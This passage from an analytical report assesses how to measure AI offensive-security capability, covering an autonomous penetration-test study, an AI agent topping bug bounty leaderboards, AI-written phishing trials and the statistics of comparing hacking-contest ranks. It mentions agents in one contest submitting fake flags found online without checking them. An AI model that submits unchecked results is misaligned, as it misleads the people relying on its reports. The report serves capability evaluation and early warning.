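Lin and colleagues say that their sample was too small for statistical tests. As a rough calculation, suppose that the ten participants were a random sample of professionals and that ARTEMIS would score 95.2 every time. The 95% confidence interval for the share of professionals it would beat then runs from about 55% to more than 99%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the participants volunteered through referrals and professional groups, and because the result for A2 comes from a single run.

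Both sides also had advantages that the ranking does not reflect. P1 had done a good deal of reconnaissance before the test machine was ready, which may explain some of the winning margin. Lin and colleagues report designing a second version of the harness after comparing the harness's work with P2's on this same network. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS benefited from its developers' knowledge of the target, an advantage no professional had.

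The test covered only one network, which consisted mostly of Unix-based systems, and a company that runs on Windows would present different problems. The most important limitation for an early warning indicator is that the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The test was also shorter than a professional engagement, which usually lasts one or two weeks.

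The study establishes that by late 2025 an autonomous agent could find several critical flaws in a large, maintained network where nobody had planted any. A baseline of ten people is too small to support the claim that the agent outperforms most professionals, but the first finding doesn't depend on that comparison.

### XBOW and the bug bounty leaderboards

Bug bounty programmes offer far more targets and human competitors. A company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays for valid reports. HackerOne runs such programmes for many companies and ranks the participants. By June 2025, XBOW, an AI agent from a company of the same name, ranked first on HackerOne's US leaderboard. Waisman (2025) reports in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the agent also ranked first worldwide in the second quarter of that year.

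The ranking is based on reputation, a running total of points. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a valid report earns 7 points, and a bounty adds 10 to 50 more, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. A report that is true but needs no action leaves the total unchanged. Senders lose 5 points for a report that doesn't apply, unless they withdraw it first, and 10 for spam.

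Under these rules, one report with an exceptional bounty earns 57 points, while four reports with small bounties earn 68. A hacker who finds many ordinary flaws can outrank one who finds a few that earn exceptional bounties. XBOW's first place was in this running total. HackerOne also publishes averages that volume doesn't inflate, and its *Expanding Reputation* describes two of them, Signal (average reputation per report) and Impact (average reputation per bounty).

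According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, its agent produced a large volume of reports, nearly 1,060 in total. The agent could scan thousands of web applications at once, and the company built a system to pick out the most promising ones. XBOW concentrated on particular kinds of flaw.

The post's own breakdown contradicts its statement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Owners had accepted 433 reports, fixing the flaws in 130 and acknowledging another 303. A further 158 were new or awaiting review. Of the rest, 208 were duplicates, 209 were informative and 36 didn't apply. Owners had therefore accepted 49% of the reports that had an outcome. Figures for AI agents across the whole platform were similar. Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) reports 560 valid submissions from autonomous agents and a validity rate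 of 49%.

The leaderboard measured XBOW's agent together with the company's staff, automated checks and targeting system. The company describes the agent as fully autonomous and says it found every flaw without help. But XBOW's security team reviewed each report before sending it, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required, and staff helped to work out which targets each programme allowed. The agent also relied on separate automated checks to weed out false findings. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, warning against accepting that a flaw exists just because a language model reports it.

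Volume matters for early warning even if skill doesn't rise, because a criminal who will take any victim profits from trying thousands of targets and needs only a few successes. Higher volume also strains defenders. HackerOne (2026) reports that companies' backlog of valid, unresolved reports grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though companies were fixing flaws faster. The ranking combines volume and skill in one number, so a rise doesn't show which has grown.

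The direct contest was also brief. In August 2025 HackerOne began listing individuals separately from companies and other groups. Its *Hacking in the Age of AI* explains the change as a way to recognise human work alongside that of AI. The same month, XBOW announced that it would stop pursuing the leaderboard.

AI companies have since competed for places on the business board. The security company FireCompass advertised a top-three place in July 2026, at a cost of about $5,000 a month, but it held that place only briefly and only when the board was filtered to American businesses and web applications. In August another company, Shinobi, said its agent was first on the business board. These results show that AI agents can find real flaws cheaply, but no longer show how agents rank against individual people.

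### What people still do better

In November 2026, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that AI is good at finding familiar types of flaw in large numbers but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse or an approval step they can skip (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). The software may do exactly what its programmers intended, so an attacker has to understand the business to see that anything is wrong. Sprague also thinks people are better at judging how much a flaw matters to the organisation. She declined to predict how long people would keep either advantage.

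In HackerOne's 2026 survey of 408 researchers, 68% said that AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties, and 72% named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. We would expect this if AI were taking over routine work. It is weaker evidence that AI can't do the harder work, because researchers may move to that work before they know how well AI will do it.

Shinobi disputes the claim, saying that its agent repeatedly found flaws in business logic. It lists 17 of them among 161 findings. Most of the others involved users who could see or do things they shouldn't, and finding those flaws also requires some understanding of what an application is for. More than 80% of the agent's reports were accepted, and the rest were duplicates. But Shinobi's staff checked every report by hand before submitting it, so the acceptance rate reflects their judgement as well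 as the agent's. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Sprague has an interest in the value of human researchers and Shinobi sells a replacement for them.

Many human attackers now use AI too. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers use the most advanced AI models. Any advantage people still have in late 2026 is therefore mostly an advantage of people with AI over AI alone.

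### Phishing

Many attackers never look for a flaw in software. They send phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise such emails, has compared AI-written phishing with the work of its own human experts three times, using simulated attacks on its customers' staff. Repeated comparisons of this kind are rare. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) gives the share of recipients who clicked:

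| Round | AI-written | Human-written | AI compared with people, according to Hoxhunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% less effective |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10% less effective |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% more effective |

Hoxhunt sums this up as a 55% improvement in AI's performance relative to people, which is the distance in percentage points between 31% below and 24% above. AI-written emails fooled slightly fewer people in 2025 than in 2023. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the click rate for human-written emails fell by almost half. Everyone in the test had received Hoxhunt's training, and Osterman Research reads the fall as a sign that people had become better at spotting human-written phishing.

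The first round isn't comparable with the later ones. In 2023 Hoxhunt used ChatGPT with a single prompt. By November 2024 it had built an agent that used details such as the recipient's role and country, and the company warns against comparing click rates from before and after that change.

The last two rounds share a design and are the most informative in the series. In four months the click rate for human-written emails barely changed, while the rate for AI-written ones rose by about a third. Hoxhunt sent 70,000 AI-written emails in each round, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But the company kept refining its agent between rounds, and one of the agent's tasks was to improve emails that people had written. The gain therefore reflects a combination of better models, a better harness and some human writing. Hoxhunt also sells the agent as part of its training, so it has a reason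 to publicise results in which the agent beats people.

Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) reports that AI-generated phishing increased 14-fold late in 2025, more than half a year after AI overtook Hoxhunt's experts. The test result came before the increase in real attacks, as an early warning should, but this is a single case, and both the test and the count of attacks come from Hoxhunt. The increase also began from a low level, as Hoxhunt had estimated that AI wrote less than 5% of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024.

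## Can ranks from different contests be compared?

A rank's percentile depends on which teams one counts, as CAI's 20th place in AI vs. Humans showed. At Cyber Apocalypse a week later, CAI placed 859th, in the top 11% of the 8,129 registered teams. Only 3,994 teams solved at least one challenge, according to Petrov and Volkov, and CAI was in the top 22% of those. They concluded that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans, but the figure is about 78% if one counts only the teams that solved a challenge.

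Neither count is quite right, because registrations include people who never played, and the count of teams that solved something leaves out those that tried and failed. At AI vs. Humans, 39% of registered teams solved something, compared with 49% at Cyber Apocalypse, so dividing by registrations inflates the AI's standing more at AI vs. Humans.

### The same solves, 22nd or 859th

Alias Robotics, the company that makes CAI, ran it for only the first three hours of Cyber Apocalypse, a five-day contest. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI was 22nd when they stopped it. By the end, another 837 teams had passed it. The same solves therefore put CAI in the top 0.3% after three hours and the top 22% at the end. The early rank overstates CAI's performance because some teams had barely started by then. The final rank may understate it because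 nobody knows what CAI would have solved in the full five days.

The company also stopped CAI early, or started it late, in other contests against people:

| Contest | Length | CAI's running time | Best rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 48 hours | 3 hours | 6th | 20th |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 5 days | 3 hours | 22nd | 859th |
| Dragos OT (industrial control systems) | 48 hours | 24 hours | 1st | 6th |
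| Pointer Overflow | 64 days | 24 hours, from day 51 | 14th | 21st |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise CAI's best ranks, claiming that it peaked in the top 1% in four of its five 2025 contests, all but the AI side of NeuroGrid. By their own figures, it reached the top 1% in only three, because they count 163 teams at AI vs. Humans, where CAI's sixth place is in the top 4%. That count is close to the number of teams that solved at least one challenge, but for Cyber Apocalypse they use the number that registered.

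They also estimate that CAI would have reached the maximum score at Pointer Overflow if it had kept going at the same pace. Their account of the Dragos contest gives a reason to doubt this, because it suggests that an agent's early pace is a poor guide to how far it will get. CAI had 15,100 points there after 10 hours and 18,900 after 20, and then it ran out of challenges it could solve.

### What else changes between contests

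Even if every agent ran for the full contest and everyone agreed on which teams to count, the challenges would still differ. Most of the challenges at Cyber Apocalypse required contact with external machines, unlike those at AI vs. Humans. If organisers followed Palisade's example and set the difficulty each year so that the latest agent would solve about half the challenges, AI entrants would score about 50% every year however fast they improved, and the improvement would show only in their rank against people.

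Organisers can also write challenges that AI can't do. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top team at a contest called Insomni'hack used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. One of the remaining three came with about eight gigabytes of data, which the organisers had to hand out physically. Another was a video game on a physical console, and the third required players to deceive the organisers in person. An autonomous agent would fail the last two because it has no body, however good it is at hacking.

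Ceilings and tie-breaks also make ranks hard to compare. When several agents stop at 19 of 20 challenges, their order depends on speed. At Cyber Apocalypse, the order depended mainly on how much each team could solve, so the two ranks measure different things even if the same agents compete in both contests.

Team size has no clear equivalent for an AI. Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 registered players, or just over two per team, and some contests have much larger teams. An AI agent's owner can run as many copies of it as they are willing to pay for. In AI vs. Humans, Claude attacked several challenges at once. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, which covers a campus contest, instead added up its agents' running times as if each had worked on one challenge after another.

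Even a yearly contest with one organiser can change its scoring rules. In 2024, the contest for AI-assisted hacking that Xi and colleagues run gave 50% of the marks for solving challenges, 30% for creativity and 20% for presentation. In 2025, it gave 30% for solving challenges and 50% for creativity, and added a bonus for autonomous approaches. Suppose one team solves 80% of the challenges and earns 60% of the creativity marks, while another solves 40% and earns 90%, and their presentation scores are equal. The first team would win by 11 points under the 2024 rules but lose by 3 under the 2025 rules, before any bonus.

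Exam boards face this problem whenever they write a new version of a test. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, sets out six requirements for treating scores on two versions as interchangeable:

- Both versions measure the same ability.
- Test-takers work under the same conditions, including time limits and permitted aids.
- Both versions are highly and equally reliable.
- Nobody, at any level of ability, has a reason to prefer one version.
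- The conversion between scores comes out the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data.
- Converting a score to the other version and back returns the original score.

Moses treats these as ideals that real tests seldom fully meet, but hacking contests fall far short of them. They don't meet the fourth, for example, because Palisade had good reason to prefer AI vs. Humans for its Claude Code agent, which did far worse at Cyber Apocalypse.

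Equipercentile equating is an old method of converting scores between two versions of a test. It matches each score on one version to the score with the same percentile rank on the other. The method relies on data that represent the same population of test-takers on both versions. Two contests that attract different kinds of entrants don't provide such data, so "top 5%" in one has no fixed equivalent in the other.

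### Two ways to build a common scale

Item response models come from educational testing, and they separate the ability of an entrant from the difficulty of a task. The simplest is the Rasch model, as set out by Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*:

probability of a solve = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

An entrant's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the entrant's ability and the task's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of who solved what. Solving half of a hard set of tasks can then count for more than solving half of an easy set, which makes the method appealing for comparing contests.

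The two-parameter version multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope, which can vary from task to task. With a steep slope, a small gain in ability turns likely failure into likely success. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this version to place 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, treating each benchmark as a single task with its own difficulty and slope. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Models with scores on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks to the common scale. In principle, the same method could use contests in place of benchmarks.

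The other approach ignores tasks and considers only who beat whom. The Bradley–Terry model gives each entrant a positive number for strength:

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

An entrant with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. The Elo ratings used in chess are the same model on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. To apply the model to a hacking contest, one can break the final ranking into pairs and count each team as having beaten every team below it. Entrants who have never met can still get comparable ratings if opponents connect them, for example if A and C have both played B.

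Writing each strength as a power of e turns the Bradley–Terry formula into the Rasch formula, with the opponent's ability in place of the task's difficulty. An attempt at a challenge can therefore be treated as a match against the challenge.

For hacking contests, though, the item response approach has two advantages. First, it uses the detailed record of solves. Bradley–Terry would count CAI's 20th place as a full win over Claude Code in 21st, even though both solved 19 challenges and CAI was just faster. Second, it avoids using pairs from a ranking, which make the evidence look larger than it is. A contest with 403 teams yields 81,003 pairs, but they all come from the same 20 challenges on the same weekend.

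### Why contests need something in common

Neither model can compare two contests that share no tasks and no entrants. Suppose agent A solves 73% of the challenges in a 2025 contest, agent B solves 73% in a 2026 contest, and the challenges within each contest are equally hard. The Rasch model fits these results if both agents have ability 1 and every challenge has difficulty 0, which would make the agents equal.

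Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the 2026 contest gives agent B an ability of 6 and its challenges a difficulty of 5. The difference is still 1, so the model still predicts 73%. But B now appears far better than A, able to solve more than 99% of A's challenges. Subtracting 5 instead would make B appear far worse. All three versions fit the results equally well, and a million more entrants in each contest would not change that. Bradley–Terry has the same problem, since multiplying every strength in one contest by ten leaves every prediction in that contest unchanged.

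The choice of zero point is harmless within a connected set of results. Ho and colleagues, for example, chose one benchmark, WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to zero. Two unconnected contests have separate zero points, and the distance between them is unknown.

Fitting software may still give an answer when two contests are unconnected. These programs often include a small penalty for values far from zero, as Ho and colleagues' does, and the penalty would centre both contests on zero. The output would look like a measurement of how the contests compare, but it would reflect an assumption that they were about equal.

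The usual remedy is an anchor, a task or entrant that appears in both events. The SAT, the American college admissions test, began using anchors in 1941. With shared tasks, the simplest method is to subtract their average difficulty on one scale from their average difficulty on the other. Suppose a few shared challenges average 1.0 on the 2025 scale and −0.5 on the 2026 scale. The difference is 1.5, and adding it to every 2026 number converts that number to the 2025 scale. An agent that scored 0.7 in 2026 therefore has an ability of 2.2 on the 2025 scale.

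This works only if the anchors are as hard in the second year as in the first. If solutions circulated in the meantime and made the anchors one unit easier, the correction would be one unit too large. Every entrant in 2026 would then seem one unit better, and we couldn't distinguish this error from real progress.

The choice of anchors matters too, because AI has not improved evenly across types of challenge. In Macaulay and colleagues' account, cryptography challenges became easy for AI first. Attacks on compiled programs stayed difficult the longest, but AI then improved at them fastest once agents could operate the necessary tools. Anchors taken only from cryptography would have shown a large gain while anchors from compiled programs showed little.

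A common rule of thumb for large collections of questions is that anchors should make up about 20% of a test. That would mean four of the 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans, or about 12 of the 62 at Cyber Apocalypse. But Fischer and colleagues simulated tests of 25 questions and concluded that tests this short need a larger share of anchors when the questions fit the Rasch model imperfectly, as contest challenges surely would.

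Contest organisers have a strong reason not to reuse challenges as anchors. Writing new ones for each event ensures that teams haven't seen them before, but it leaves no shared tasks to link one year's results to the next. An organiser could keep a few challenges secret and reuse them, but hundreds or thousands of teams would already have seen them, and players like to publish their solutions.

### A trial with three shared agents

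Using entrants who competed in both contests as a link avoids that difficulty. Exam researchers call this method common-person equating, and *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* describes how people who take both versions of a test act as anchors. Palisade's two contests allow a rough trial of the method, because three agents entered both within a fortnight.

In the Rasch model, if all the challenges in a contest are equally hard, an agent's ability minus their difficulty equals its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved challenges. An agent's ability should be the same in both contests, so the drop in its log-odds measures how much harder Cyber Apocalypse was. All three agents should show roughly the same drop.

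| Agent | AI vs. Humans | Log-odds | Cyber Apocalypse | Log-odds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 2.94 | 20 of 62 | −0.74 | 3.7 |
| Claude Code | 19 of 20 | 2.94 | 5 of 62 | −2.43 | 5.4 |
| React&Plan | 14 of 20 | 0.85 | 2 of 62 | −3.40 | 4.2 |

All three figures show that Cyber Apocalypse was much harder for agents, but they differ by up to 1.7 units, a fivefold difference in the odds of solving a challenge. This is partly because Palisade's harness couldn't deal with external machines, so Claude Code was in effect a weaker agent in the second contest. The ceiling also makes the figures unstable. If CAI had solved 18 challenges at AI vs. Humans instead of 19, its drop would have been 2.9.

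The study of paper and computer exams flags people whose two results disagree sharply and reports the link with and without them. There are three agents here, so leaving one out would discard a third of the evidence. Human teams that entered both contests could supply many more anchors, but only if a contest that is harder for people is harder for AI by the same amount.

### Do people and AI find the same tasks hard?

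The Rasch model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every entrant. The campus contest included twelve autonomous agents, so it can be used to test this assumption.

On one cryptography challenge, 51% of human teams and 75% of agents succeeded. On a logic puzzle, the figures were 44% and about 92%. So the puzzle was harder than the cryptography challenge for people but easier for agents. In Rasch units, the agents' advantage was about 1.1 on the cryptography challenge and 2.6 on the puzzle. If a single scale fit both groups, the advantage would be about the same on both. In reverse engineering, the agents' solve rate was about 10 percentage points below that of the human teams.

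With only twelve agents, 75% and 92% are nine and eleven agents, so the reversal between those two challenges could be chance. The explanation in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* makes the broader mismatch more credible. Agents did best on challenges that mainly required writing and running some code, and worst on those that required many tools and long interaction with a changing system. The Stanford penetration test had a similar result on a real network, where most of the professionals found a critical flaw through a graphical interface and the AI agent missed it.

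Specialists in testing call this differential item functioning, which means that people of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly because they belong to different groups. An exam board may drop such a question. But if contest organisers dropped every challenge that suits one side, they would lose much of the contest, and what remained might not resemble hacking.

Agents that use the same model can also perform differently. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the NYU harness solved all three cryptography challenges at the campus contest and one of the four forensics challenges. The Cybench harness solved none in cryptography and two in forensics. "Difficulty for AI" is therefore also an average over harnesses.

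Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model but defend it as a useful simplification. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their single scale accounted for 81% of the variation in results on average. The exceptions followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. These results support putting AI models on a common scale with one another. The data did not include people, so the results don't extend to them, and the benchmarks covered much more than hacking.

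It is therefore safer to estimate difficulty for AI from AI results alone. People and AI can still compete on the same challenges, but the result applies only to that mix of challenges. Time horizons order tasks by how long people need for them, so they also depend on people and AI finding roughly the same tasks hard.

### Hack The Box's yearly contest

The nearest thing to a repeated event is Hack The Box's annual contest for company security teams, now called the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. Hack The Box has published figures for three years:

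| Year | Median time of a solve, from the start | Teams that solved everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.1 hours | 2 |
| 2025 | 16.3 hours | 3 |
| 2026 | 13.8 hours | 15 |

The median time almost halved. Hack The Box calls AI "a leading accelerator" but acknowledges that its data can't isolate a cause. The number of challenges, their mix, the competitors, their preparation and their tools all changed. A caption in the same document describes the difficulty as comparable across the three years, but a note beneath it repeats that the challenge mix changed.

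The median can also fall when nobody has become faster. A contest with five solves, at hours 5, 10, 26, 30 and 40, has a median of 26. If the same teams repeat their performance exactly the next year, and four newcomers each solve one easy challenge, at hours 3, 4, 6 and 8, the median drops to 8. Real improvement can raise the median, because a team that becomes able to solve the hardest challenges adds solves late in the contest.

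The timing of the change also differs between the two columns. About 80% of the fall in the median came between 2024 and 2025, when the number of complete solutions rose only from two to three. Most of the rise in complete solutions came a year later, when the median fell much less. Macaulay and colleagues report that players noticed a sudden improvement in AI's contest performance around January and February 2026. That would fit the jump to 15 teams, but it can't explain the drop in solve times, which had mostly happened by 2025.

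Agents entered under their own accounts can't explain much of the faster solving either. They submitted 4.2% of the flags in 2026. Even if all of those flags came early, removing them would move the median by only about two percentiles. If AI was responsible for the faster solves, most of its effect must have come through people who used it and submitted the flags themselves, and the published figures don't count those people separately.

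Hack The Box could make the series much more informative by repeating some unpublished challenges each year, reporting times for teams that entered in consecutive years, and asking every team what AI it used. The repeated challenges would show whether the contest had become easier. The returning teams' times would show whether the same people had become faster, and the answers about AI use would help explain why.

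### Comparisons that hold up

Comparing CAI's 20th place in March 2025 with the 18th place of KAIST's agent at Codegate in July 2026 can't show whether AI improved between the two contests. The challenges and competitors were different, and no agent took part in both.

Comparing agents within one event is much safer. Everyone gets the same challenges and rules, so CAI solving 20 challenges at Cyber Apocalypse while Claude Code solved five is good evidence that CAI was the better system for that contest. The harnesses differed, so the result is not evidence about the underlying models. The comparison also depends on the agents having similar running times and amounts of human help, which organisers would have to record. An agent can also be compared with the people in the same event, as long as nobody extends the result to a different mix of challenges.

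The best way to measure progress over time is to run old and new agents on the same archived set of tasks. The campus study is close to a template for this. Its twelve configurations faced the same 17 challenges, with up to three attempts at each and a spending limit for every attempt, which for Sonnet 4.5 was $3, then $5, then $10. Repeating the study with a later model would require choosing whether to set the limit in dollars or tokens. If prices fall, the same dollars buy more computing, so a token limit better isolates improvement in the model, though a dollar limit is more relevant to what an attacker can afford.

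An archive also preserves the human scoreboard. The best agent's 4,900 points would have come second in that contest, and a later agent that scored 6,000 would have beaten the same teams on the same challenges. Its rank would mean the same thing in 2028 as in 2026, whereas ranks from live contests in different years may not be comparable. But the archive leaves little room to measure further improvement, since the best agent already solved 12 of the 17 challenges. The researchers also plan to release the challenges, which will let others repeat the test but make it more likely that future models have seen the answers.

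An old agent may be the cheapest anchor for live contests. Organisers could enter the same model in the same harness every year, with the same budget, and measure new agents by how far they finish ahead of it. It would have to be a model that anyone can download and keep, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

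## Which people enter, and how does that affect the result?

An AI's rank in a contest depends on which people choose to enter, how hard they try and when they stop. The people will change from year to year, so the AI's rank can change even if the organiser enters the same agent.

Who enters depends first on who hears about the contest. News of most contests spreads through university clubs, training platforms and listing sites, so it reaches students and hobbyists more than working hackers. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, an article for the security company OtterSec, Debono (2026) describes the overwhelming majority of the CTF community as students. At picoCTF in 2026, 30% of the 14,286 participants were still at school, according to Kearns and colleagues.

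Registering takes a few minutes, and many teams do nothing more. Roughly two thirds of the human-only teams that registered for NeuroGrid never solved a challenge. The AI teams' advantage in that contest narrowed near the top of the rankings.

The teams that do score choose how long to keep going. Some stop when the remaining challenges look too hard, others when they need to sleep. The scoreboard doesn't show which teams reached their limit and which stopped early. An agent can keep working until its budget runs out, so it may outrank people who would have beaten it with a few more hours' effort. At the Airbnb contest, enough people kept going to overtake Claude, which fell from 4th place to 39th.

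### Students, finalists and paid professionals

An AI's rank in an open contest probably overstates how well it compares with working attackers, meaning people who break into systems for a living, because so many entrants are beginners. One example is the campus contest in which the best agent would have come second. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* gives the backgrounds of 41 of the 95 participants. Of these 41, 34 were undergraduates, 17 had never played in a CTF, and only three counted as experts.

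An invited final makes an AI attacker look weaker because its human opponents are unusually skilled. Codegate's qualifier had already eliminated nearly everyone of ordinary ability, so the 18th-place finish by KAIST's agent probably understates how well it would do against a typical criminal.

Professionals recruited by referral, like some of those in the Stanford penetration test, are likely to be better than average for their trade, because people tend to recommend colleagues they respect. That also lowers the AI's rank, though probably by less than an invited final does. Paying participants makes low effort less of a problem, because someone paid for a set number of hours is less likely to quit early than a student playing for fun.

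All of this assumes a skilled attacker. An unskilled one might finish near the bottom of an open contest, so an agent with even a mediocre rank could be well ahead of him.

It is also unclear how closely contest players resemble real attackers. Their skills overlap at the top level. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player from a leading international team, mentions Australian teammates who excel in bug bounty programmes and enter Pwn2Own, where contestants attack current commercial products. But attackers have options that a puzzle contest doesn't offer, such as buying a stolen password or trying again next month. They also have to avoid getting caught, while contest players can be as conspicuous as the rules allow. No ransomware gang has been ranked in a CTF, so any estimate of where one would place would be a guess.

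### When people stop entering

In a hypothetical contest with 1,000 entrants, an AI ranks 101st, or in about the top 10%. The next year, the weakest 500 people don't enter and everyone else performs as before. The AI is still 101st, but now out of 500, or in about the top 20%. It seems to have fallen behind, although neither the AI nor anyone above it has changed.

If the best 50 entrants had left instead, the AI would have risen to 51st of 950, in about the top 5%. If both groups had left, it would have been 51st of 450, in about the top 11%. Its percentile would have barely changed even though more than half of the field had left, so a stable percentile doesn't show that the field stayed the same.

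Strong players and beginners may both be leaving. *The CTF scene is dead* reports that many strong teams have stopped playing, play with fewer people or struggle to reach the top ten. It also argues that beginners get discouraged when teams using AI fill the rankings above them. This is one player's account, and it doesn't count how many people have left.

Disqualifications change ranks in the same way. In 2026, Brigham Young University's contest, BYUCTF, banned all use of AI to solve challenges. *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), by one of the organisers, reports that they had to remove 65 teams, including the entire top 21, to get ten they trusted. Some of the bans were for other offences, such as sharing flags or using a second account to get extra guesses. The team that ended up tenth must have been around 75th on the original scoreboard. An AI entrant with the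 same score would have ranked about 75th or about 10th, depending on how thoroughly the organisers checked everyone else.

### Human teams with agents of their own

Even when the same people return, they may bring AI with them. At its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Hack The Box counted 93 designated agent accounts in 54 teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. Hack The Box acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents made those teams better. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner.

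Only 46 of the accounts were active, so at least eight of the 54 teams had registered an agent that did nothing. Apart from these idle accounts, declared use of agents is a lower bound on real use, because a player can run an agent privately and submit the flag it finds from an ordinary account, where it counts as a human solve.

Undeclared AI use can be widespread. RITSEC, a student-run contest in the United States, banned autonomous solving by AI in spring 2026. According to *ritsec 2026* (2026), written by the organiser in charge of the contest's challenges, about 800 teams competed and the organisers disqualified just over 100 for using AI. Of the top 50 teams in the CTFtime rankings at the time, 36 took part, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them. They checked only the top of the scoreboard, so these figures can't show whether strong teams use AI more than weak ones. The organiser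 is confident that a full check would have caught many more.

Asking teams whether they used AI wouldn't reliably identify those that did either, because some RITSEC players hid their AI use from their own teammates. Employees of Anthropic also appear to have run one of the banned teams, and employees of the Chinese AI developer Z.ai another, so a team that looks human may be a developer testing its model. Someone from Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat.

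People can also misjudge how they will use AI. Before the campus contest, 80% of the participants in the study expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. During the contest, they most often pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested. These players had access to the same Claude models as the autonomous agents, so the agent whose result was equivalent to second place was partly competing against people with AI.

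### What changed at picoCTF

picoCTF provides the longest record of how a field of entrants has changed. Kearns and colleagues used the platform's records of its yearly contests from 2021 to 2026, including the time of each solve. In 2026, 2,978 teams made 116,127 solves in ten days. The tie among the top fifty teams was only one of several abrupt changes:

| Measure | Earlier contests | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
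| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71–92% | 100% |
| Hard challenges solved across the whole field | 5–7% | Over 18% |
| Median time before any team solved a hard challenge | 40–340 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Active newcomers who solved a hard challenge | 20–26% (2021, 2023 and 2024) | Nearly half |
| US school teams that solved a hard challenge | About one in five (2025) | Half |

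The fall to five minutes is the most dramatic change, but a few entrants with good agents could have produced it, because a first solve takes only one fast team. The results for newcomers and school teams are more informative because they cover a much larger part of the field.

Kearns and colleagues consider three explanations other than AI. One is that the challenges became easier. They reply that the 2026 challenges involved kinds of flaw that had once taken days to exploit, but this depends on the organisers' own judgement of difficulty. Another is that answers leaked. The timing of the fast solves in 2026 is a good argument against this, because they came from the top teams as soon as the contest opened, whereas leaks usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams.

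Kearns and colleagues make a weaker case against the third explanation, an influx of talented entrants. They argue that if the field had simply become more talented, performance would have risen uniformly, whereas newcomers did better and returning players improved less. Among 800 players who returned in 2022, 84% raised their percentile rank, compared with 41% of 3,824 who returned after 2023. But percentile ranks are relative, so strong newcomers push returning players down even if those players have improved. An influx of talent could produce this pattern just as AI could. The 2022 figure may also be unusually high, because picoCTF expanded its beginner track that year, which could have brought in more novices for returning players to outrank.

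AI is still the most likely main cause, because the change was so sudden. Ordinary teaching or recruitment seems unlikely to have raised the share of successful US school teams from a fifth to a half in one year. There is also some direct evidence that agents took part. Several participants told the organisers that their agents had found fake flags online and submitted them without checking. Some of these participants were contesting disqualification, which gave them a reason to blame the software, but blaming it meant admitting they had used an agent.

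### How a tie can hide progress

If AI makes human teams better, a contest can hide the progress of the AI entrants. The Rasch model, which measures ability in units called logits, helps show how.

In another invented example, an AI leads a reference team by 1.1 logits, so it has a 75% chance of solving a challenge that the team has a 50% chance of solving. Over the next year, the team starts using AI tools, which raise its ability by 1.5 logits. If the AI and the team are then tied, the AI must have improved by 0.4 logits (1.5 − 1.1) despite losing its lead.

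The tie alone doesn't show any of this. The two would also have tied if the tools had added 3 logits and the AI had gained 1.9. Retesting both entrants on challenges like the original one would help, because each would now succeed about 82% of the time, up from 50% for the team and 75% for the AI. Testing the team without its tools would show how much of its gain came from them.

The team's improvement may be a more important warning sign than the AI's. The team has become much better at hacking by using AI, and criminals can use similar tools. An indicator that triggers only when an autonomous agent outperforms human teams would miss this.

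### Do open contests still measure human skill?

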